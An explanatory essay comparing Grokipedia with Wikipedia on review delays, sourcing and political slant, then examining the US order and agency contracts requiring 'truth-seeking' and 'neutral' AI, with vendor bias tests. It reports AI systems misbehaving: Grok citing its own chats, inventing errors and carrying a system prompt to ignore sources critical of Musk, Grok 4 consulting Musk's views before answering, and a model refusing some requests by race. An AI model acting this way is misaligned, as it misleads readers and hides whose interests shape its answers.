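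The reviews stopped around 24 April 2026. By early August, 13,002 proposals were waiting, and none of about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after the reviews stopped showed any change to its text. An encyclopedia that isn't updated can become inaccurate even if nobody adds a false sentence. For example, SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, went public on 12 June, and its entry still did not mention this weeks later, although several readers had suggested adding it.

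The record of past decisions had also become unreliable. xAI seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia in March. The software could then no longer find the passages that readers had highlighted, so it relabelled many accepted corrections as rejected. In the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits appeared as rejected, although the text seemed to contain them.

According to Adair, updates to Grokipedia resumed in late September after a five-month pause. The Russian journalist Монахова reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok had by then checked the entries on Barack Obama and Musk.

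### What the entries cite

Triedman and Mantzarlis rated the sources cited in Grokipedia's launch entries in two ways. One used Wikipedia's list of sources that its editors have often discussed, which covers 880 websites. The other used scores from 0 to 1 that Hause Lin and colleagues had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
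| Citations to sites they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one site they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for entries without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| Citations to sites that Lin and colleagues score at 0.6 or above | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first four rows partly measure compliance with Wikipedia's sourcing rules. Wikipedia's editors discourage one another from citing sites they have rated poorly, so Wikipedia was bound to do well. If they had wrongly given a conservative newspaper a poor rating, every Grokipedia citation of it would count as a fault. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, although he did this research independently.

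The last row supports the same conclusion and is better evidence because it avoids the circularity, though the experts behind those ratings could share some of the editors' opinions. Neither method rates most of the citations, and neither tests whether a cited page supports the sentence citing it or whether that sentence is true. The study shows that Grok applied looser standards than Wikipedia's editors and makes it likely that Grok's sources were worse on average, but it doesn't measure the rate of false statements.

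Some citations can be judged without anyone's list of reliable sources. Grokipedia's launch entries cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of the total, and cited conversations with Grok 1,050 times. The citations to Grok add no evidence, because Grok also generated the entries. One supports a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt and links to a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's reply ended with a note that some of the material was speculative.

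*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) classifies sources by type instead of reliability. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the October 2026 version uses new data from September on 1,000 subjects whose Wikipedia articles are among the most often revised. A language model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, while academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cited think tanks and campaigning organisations 2.7 times as heavily as Wikipedia did, and posts by private individuals 4.9 times as heavily. By September it was also citing its own entries, 269 times in 29 of the 1,000 articles.

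Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to contradict this, because they found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. The results probably differ partly because the teams counted different things. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the later sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. A count of academic websites misses these books, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each book itself, often as academic. Their categories also have unclear boundaries. When two language models disagreed about a citation's type, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time.

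Citing different types of sources also doesn't necessarily mean citing better or worse ones. A government's own figures may be the best source on its budget, and a newspaper the best on yesterday's election. But someone who writes about vaccines mainly from campaigners' reports will find different facts from someone who starts with medical journals.

### Slant in both encyclopedias

Vlahos and colleagues tried to measure slant directly. On 26 March 2026 they collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who served in government between 2016 and 2023. Experts had already scored the politicians' parties on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and equality for gay and transgender people. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok) then rated every article on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in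 favour).

On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased in one direction or the other. Every judge rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok itself, which rated 65.6% of Grokipedia's articles and 70.0% of Wikipedia's as neutral.

Politicians scored 0.22 points higher on Grokipedia when their party was one standard deviation further to the economic right, which had no significant effect on Wikipedia. When their party was one standard deviation more supportive of gay and transgender equality, they scored 0.10 points lower on Grokipedia and 0.08 points higher on Wikipedia. These shifts are small on a scale from −2 to +2, but they extend across a large number of articles.

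A favourable article isn't necessarily biased. If the right-wing ministers in the sample had governed better, an accurate encyclopedia would describe them more favourably. Comparing two articles on the same minister partly controls for how well they governed, but it can't show which article is closer to the truth.

The judges' standard is also open to question. Vlahos and colleagues took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. But developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so the judges may have already learned its idea of neutrality during training. The judges also differed in strictness, with DeepSeek rating 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Nobody has checked their ratings against those of human readers.

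Musk's complaint about Wikipedia still has some support. Earlier research reviewed by Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia's tone was somewhat more negative about public figures on the right than on the left. It also traced some of the bias to the editors, who are predominantly young, white, male and Western. An encyclopedia that corrected this bias would be an improvement, but Grokipedia seems to favour different politicians, and by a larger amount.

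Hadad and colleagues found less difference. They had a language model label each sentence in the openings of 374 Wikipedia articles and their counterparts in the launch version of Grokipedia, on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. Subjects that got more praise on Wikipedia usually got more on Grokipedia too, and who did what to whom was largely the same in both, so Grok had left most of Wikipedia's account in place. It had changed the tone for certain people, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, whose Grokipedia openings had more praise and less controversy.

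### Errors and additions

Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word entry about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word entry. As their subject, he could check the entries more thoroughly than most people. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because Grokipedia's error rate would produce four errors in 700 words. Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up from nothing. A second Grokipedia entry under his name merged him with a baseball manager who died in 2002.

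In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online misinformation, describes a more damaging mistake in her original Grokipedia entry. The entry accused her team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She says that this never happened and that the entry relied on a hostile commentator.

Two people checking their own entries are not a representative sample, and Adair also saw advantages in Grokipedia. He thought Wikipedia's article on him dwelt on trivial events, underplayed larger ones and left out all criticism of his work. He found Grokipedia good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet, and it often added content and context that Wikipedia lacked. Triedman and Mantzarlis give the example of the Canadian actress Ellen David, whose career Wikipedia squeezed into one very long sentence, while Grokipedia had a readable summary with a table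 of her roles. DiResta and Robertson also describe many of Grokipedia's entries as thorough and well structured.

### Two openings on media bias

Facts can settle how tall Bill Adair is, but it is harder to decide what an entry should include, even when every sentence in it is accurate. Triedman and Mantzarlis compare the two encyclopedias' openings on "Media bias in the United States", and their content is roughly as follows.

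| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How bias changed from the partisan newspapers of the 18th century to the internet | A left-liberal slant in major news outlets |
| Cause | People stopped paying for news, and the internet let anyone publish | Journalists' political views are unbalanced |
| Result | Responsible journalism became hard to sustain | Coverage favours progressive accounts and treats conservatives unfavourably |

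Most of this is true or at least defensible. Early American newspapers were openly partisan, and anyone can now publish online. Surveys have found far more Democrats than Republicans among American journalists. Yet someone who read only Wikipedia's opening would mainly blame untrained amateurs, while a reader of only Grokipedia's would blame professional newsrooms.

Grokipedia's first sentence is wrong in one respect. It defines media bias as a slant to the left, but people also use the term for a slant to the right. If the sentence said instead that some researchers have found a left-liberal slant in major outlets, it would be true, but readers would come away with much the same impression.

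Requiring every sentence to be true does little to constrain an article. Suppose an editor has 40 true statements about a politician, half favourable and half unfavourable, and room for five in the opening. The editor can choose the five in 658,008 ways, all of which would pass a fact-check. Of these, 15,504 contain only favourable statements and another 15,504 contain only unfavourable ones.

Reporting what other people said doesn't solve the problem. Harrison points out in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* that the entry on Musk includes a former SpaceX employee's remark that he was "the best mentor I ever had". The entry on the British prime minister Keir Starmer said that his time as chief prosecutor "drew criticism", including over the handling of complaints against the broadcaster Jimmy Savile. Both are true reports of what people said. But a statement that someone drew criticism becomes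 true as soon as anybody criticises him, and Starmer's critics include Musk, who owns Grokipedia. LawZero's method of rewriting claims as reports would leave both sentences as they are.

One remedy is to give each point space in proportion to its place in the sources, which is roughly Wikipedia's policy. The result then depends on which sources count. Suppose 20% of newspaper articles about a politician concern a scandal, and 70% of posts on X do. A ten-sentence opening would then have two sentences about the scandal if it followed the newspapers and seven if it followed X. The dispute about which sources are reliable is therefore also about how much space each point should get.

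The phrase "the whole truth" in Musk's promise comes from the oath that witnesses take in court. Witnesses can keep that oath because the lawyers' questions limit what is relevant. An encyclopedia entry has no such limit, so whoever writes it has to decide what readers need to know.

### From one company to the general question

xAI's record is poor by the standard it set itself. In 2025 it repeatedly released instructions that it then had to disown or correct, and at least one that it blamed was missing from the prompts it had published. In 2026 it left thousands of corrections unanswered for five months without telling the people who had written them.

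Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that xAI has not documented how Grok finds sources or what instructions it follows, so Grokipedia's choice of sources could come from the model, the search system, the instructions or some combination. The slant therefore doesn't prove that Musk or anyone else ordered it. Nor does it show that the encyclopedia has a goal of its own, since Grok could produce the slant by following an instruction to distrust the media, or just by relying on whatever its searches return.

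A badly run project is also weak evidence about what is possible. Many of Grokipedia's faults could be fixed on factual grounds. Another operator could tell the two Bill Adairs apart, refuse to cite its own chatbot and answer corrections promptly. It would still have to choose which five of the 40 statements to put first, even if nobody at the company was interested in politics.

The choice need not be partisan, however. An operator could publish a list of sources and a rule for dividing the space before writing any entries, then apply them equally to entries about its owner and its owner's opponents. Critics could still object to the list, but they could name the source they wanted to add and see how much the entry would change.

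## The United States rule that federal AI be truth-seeking and neutral

In July 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an attempt to define truthful AI precisely enough for a contract (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to other customers.

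Under the rule, truth-seeking means that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Despite the word "seeking", this standard applies to a model's answers, so a predictor without a goal could meet it.

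Ideological neutrality means that models must not take sides between political parties or slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user's prompt calls for those judgements or the user can easily find out about them.

In December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which told agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025). He repeated both principles but left out the phrase "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends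 it, and it doesn't bind national security systems.

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. For some uses they may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests, the kinds of output its filters block, and any changes it made to comply with foreign regulations. They may also ask for the system prompt, especially its instructions for when information is incomplete or open to interpretation. An accurate disclosure of Grok's system prompt would have revealed the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk.

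### Facts and contested judgements in the definitions

Some of the order's wording sets a standard that anyone could check against facts, and some of it doesn't.

| Requirement | Could facts settle whether a model meets it? |
|---|---|
| Answer factual questions truthfully | Yes, where the answer is known |
| Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete | Partly: one can test whether a model is calibrated, but someone has to decide which information is reliable |
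| Prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Partly: the order doesn't specify what they take priority over |
| Do not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI | No: someone has to decide what counts as a dogma, and the order names one |
| Do not intentionally build in ideological judgements that users can't see | Partly: one can check what a developer disclosed, but people disagree about which judgements are ideological |

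The government's rationale is that ideology makes AI less accurate. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order protects Americans from outputs driven by ideologies like DEI "at the cost of accuracy". The order's first example supports this. An AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for images of them. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after similar complaints. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. A picture that changes the Founding Fathers' race is historically wrong, whatever one thinks of diversity, and the value-free ideal forbids letting a social aim override the historical record in this way.

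The other two examples don't involve accuracy. One model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. It treated the groups unequally but made no false statement. Another asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Most people would find that answer absurd, but the mistake is about what matters more, and checking historical or scientific records couldn't correct it.

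The order's account of DEI also mixes the two kinds of fault. It includes suppressing or distorting factual information about race or sex, which truth-seeking already rules out, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether people have unconscious biases, and how much these affect behaviour, are questions for psychologists. A government that classes unconscious bias as part of a destructive ideology has taken a position before looking at the evidence. A developer could reasonably wonder whether a model is allowed to report a well-conducted study that finds such a bias.

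Four civil liberties groups criticised this wording in April 2026, when it appeared in a draft federal contract. Their *Request for Comment* (CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, 2026) argued that the draft left terms such as "objectivity" undefined, that nobody can define or measure ideological neutrality technically, and that a rule can't demand unbiased AI while listing the views it disfavours. The third objection is the strongest, because a rule that named only "dogmas such as free-market economics" would not be neutral either. The second goes too far, because one can measure whether a model treats two opposing requests alike, even though nobody can measure neutrality as a whole.

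### From the order to contracts

The Department of Energy wrote its own definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers. Under the department's contract clause, a truth-seeking system is oriented toward factual, grounded and accurate outputs with documented limitations. A neutral system by default doesn't systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, check every year that the system still complies, and correct any systematic bias at their own expense. If they fail to, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The letter exempts the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run the national laboratories,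 because applying the policy to research is complicated.

This definition is more even-handed than the order's because it doesn't name any dogma. But it protects every "viewpoint", including false ones. The belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and a model that rejects it by default puts it at a disadvantage. The order's wording avoids this problem, because reporting what the evidence supports isn't manipulation.

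The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma in its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The draft also let the government test models with its own benchmarks and keep the methods secret. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), required the government to explain a finding of non-compliance and give the contractor a chance to fix the problem. EPIC (2026) objected that officials could still judge models by undefined standards, and that companies might adjust their models to suit whichever administration was in office.

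GSA issued the final version on 28 September, replacing both principles with one duty. Contractors must use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The government may still test for unsolicited ideological content, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another public comment period.

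The Pentagon, by contrast, kept both the truth-seeking and neutrality principles and called compliance mandatory in a memo of 20 October, as Harper (2026) describes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A company selling the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon could therefore have to promise neutrality in its Pentagon contract but only accuracy and objectivity in its GSA contract.

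As of late November 2026, no agency was publicly known to have ended a contract for breach of the principles. Early that year, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but that dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### How companies measure neutrality

Vought's memorandum gives "prompt pairs" on political topics as an example of a bias test. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, the first request was for an essay in favour of a Democratic health policy and the second was for an essay in favour of the Republican alternative. A Claude model graded whether the two answers were equal in depth, engagement and quality. The percentages below are the shares of pairs it graded as even-handed.

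| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The test's standard is symmetry, which makes sense for a debate about values. But if the evidence is much stronger for one policy, an honest essay for the other will have less to draw on. Anthropic also had to decide which positions to pair, since pairing "the Earth is round" with "the Earth is flat" would penalise a model for being accurate. A model that refused every request would be perfectly symmetrical, so Anthropic measured refusals separately. Comparing pairs of essays also wouldn't reveal some habits, such as Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Grok 4 scored highly.

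OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores each answer on its own, from 0 to 1, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

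This test depends on a view of how an assistant should behave. For example, giving a frank opinion counts as a fault, even if someone asked for the opinion and it is well argued. To judge whether a model is "covering only one side", someone must also decide which questions have two sides worth covering.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's actual answers, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased. Both companies used their own models to grade the answers, and developers have since replaced all the models tested.

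### When accuracy and even treatment conflict

Suppose two parties each make 100 factual claims, and 80 of the first party's claims are true but only 60 of the second's. A perfectly accurate model would reject 20 claims from the first party and 40 from the second. To reject equal numbers, it would have to accept false claims or reject true ones. This conflict between accuracy and equal results has the same source as the one over COMPAS, where two groups reoffended at different rates. But prejudice can also make a model reject more of one party's claims, so unequal results alone don't show whether a model is accurate or prejudiced.

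Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that training for truth could shift a model's politics. They trained reward models only on data that separated true statements from false ones, then used them to score nearly 14,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The gap was especially large for climate, energy and labour unions, and small or reversed for taxes and the death penalty.

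This doesn't show that the left is right more often. Many of the statements were opinions about policy, which facts alone can't make true. Another language model had written the statements, so differences in style could have affected the scores. The reward models may also have picked up associations from earlier training on ordinary text. Fulay and colleagues looked for political content in the truthfulness data but could not fully explain the result. The models were small and are old. If the finding holds for larger models, a developer could produce a slant while aiming only at accuracy. This wouldn't break the order's ban on intentional bias, but the model might still fail the Energy Department's test for systematic bias.

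In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested the neutrality of AI models by asking more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived most of the models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But participants did not rate accuracy, so a model could have improved its rating by giving vaguer answers.

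Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued the same year that full political neutrality is impossible, because people disagree about what is neutral and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. They still think developers should approximate it, since neutrality comes in degrees. Their eight techniques include declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views, being open about a slant, and offering users a range of models with different leanings. Each has a drawback. For example, declining to answer withholds information, and presenting several views can make a weak one look stronger than it is. The order already lets developers build in ideological judgements that users can readily see, so a company could comply with that provision by disclosing a bias instead of removing it.

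### The origin of Covid-19 under both principles

The cause of the Covid-19 pandemic is a historical question that is also political. An expert group at the World Health Organization said in June 2025 that the available evidence mostly pointed to a virus that spread from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared important data. Among American intelligence agencies, the CIA and the Energy Department favoured a laboratory accident with low confidence, while several others leaned towards spread from animals.

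| Question | Truth-seeking answer | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did doctors identify the first cases? | Wuhan | Wuhan |
| Has anyone established the cause? | No | No |
| Which explanation is more likely? | Whichever the evidence supports, and by how much | On the Energy Department's wording, neither |
| Should China pay compensation? | The relevant facts, which don't settle it | The main positions, without choosing one |

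The principles agree on the first two questions, and both rule out an answer that presents either explanation as certain. On the last question, neutrality gives guidance where truth-seeking cannot. They conflict on the third. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% probability of an animal origin. A model that reports 80% has an expected logarithmic penalty of 0.50, while one that reports even odds to avoid favouring anyone has a penalty of 0.69. If new documents from a laboratory reversed the probabilities, the first model would change its answer, but the second would still report even odds.

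The facts may not determine the 80% figure either, because it depends partly on a prior estimate of how often laboratories leak viruses. Under the order, models should acknowledge uncertainty, which suggests reporting a range and explaining what it depends on.

The White House has already taken a position on the origin of Covid-19. In November 2026 the website menu shown with its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Protects the Executive's Privileges* (White House, 2026) linked to a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". An official who accepted that page as true could object that a model giving an 80% probability of animal origin was inaccurate or ideological. A company that changed its model's answer to keep the contract would break both principles, because it would be replacing its best estimate with a political judgement.
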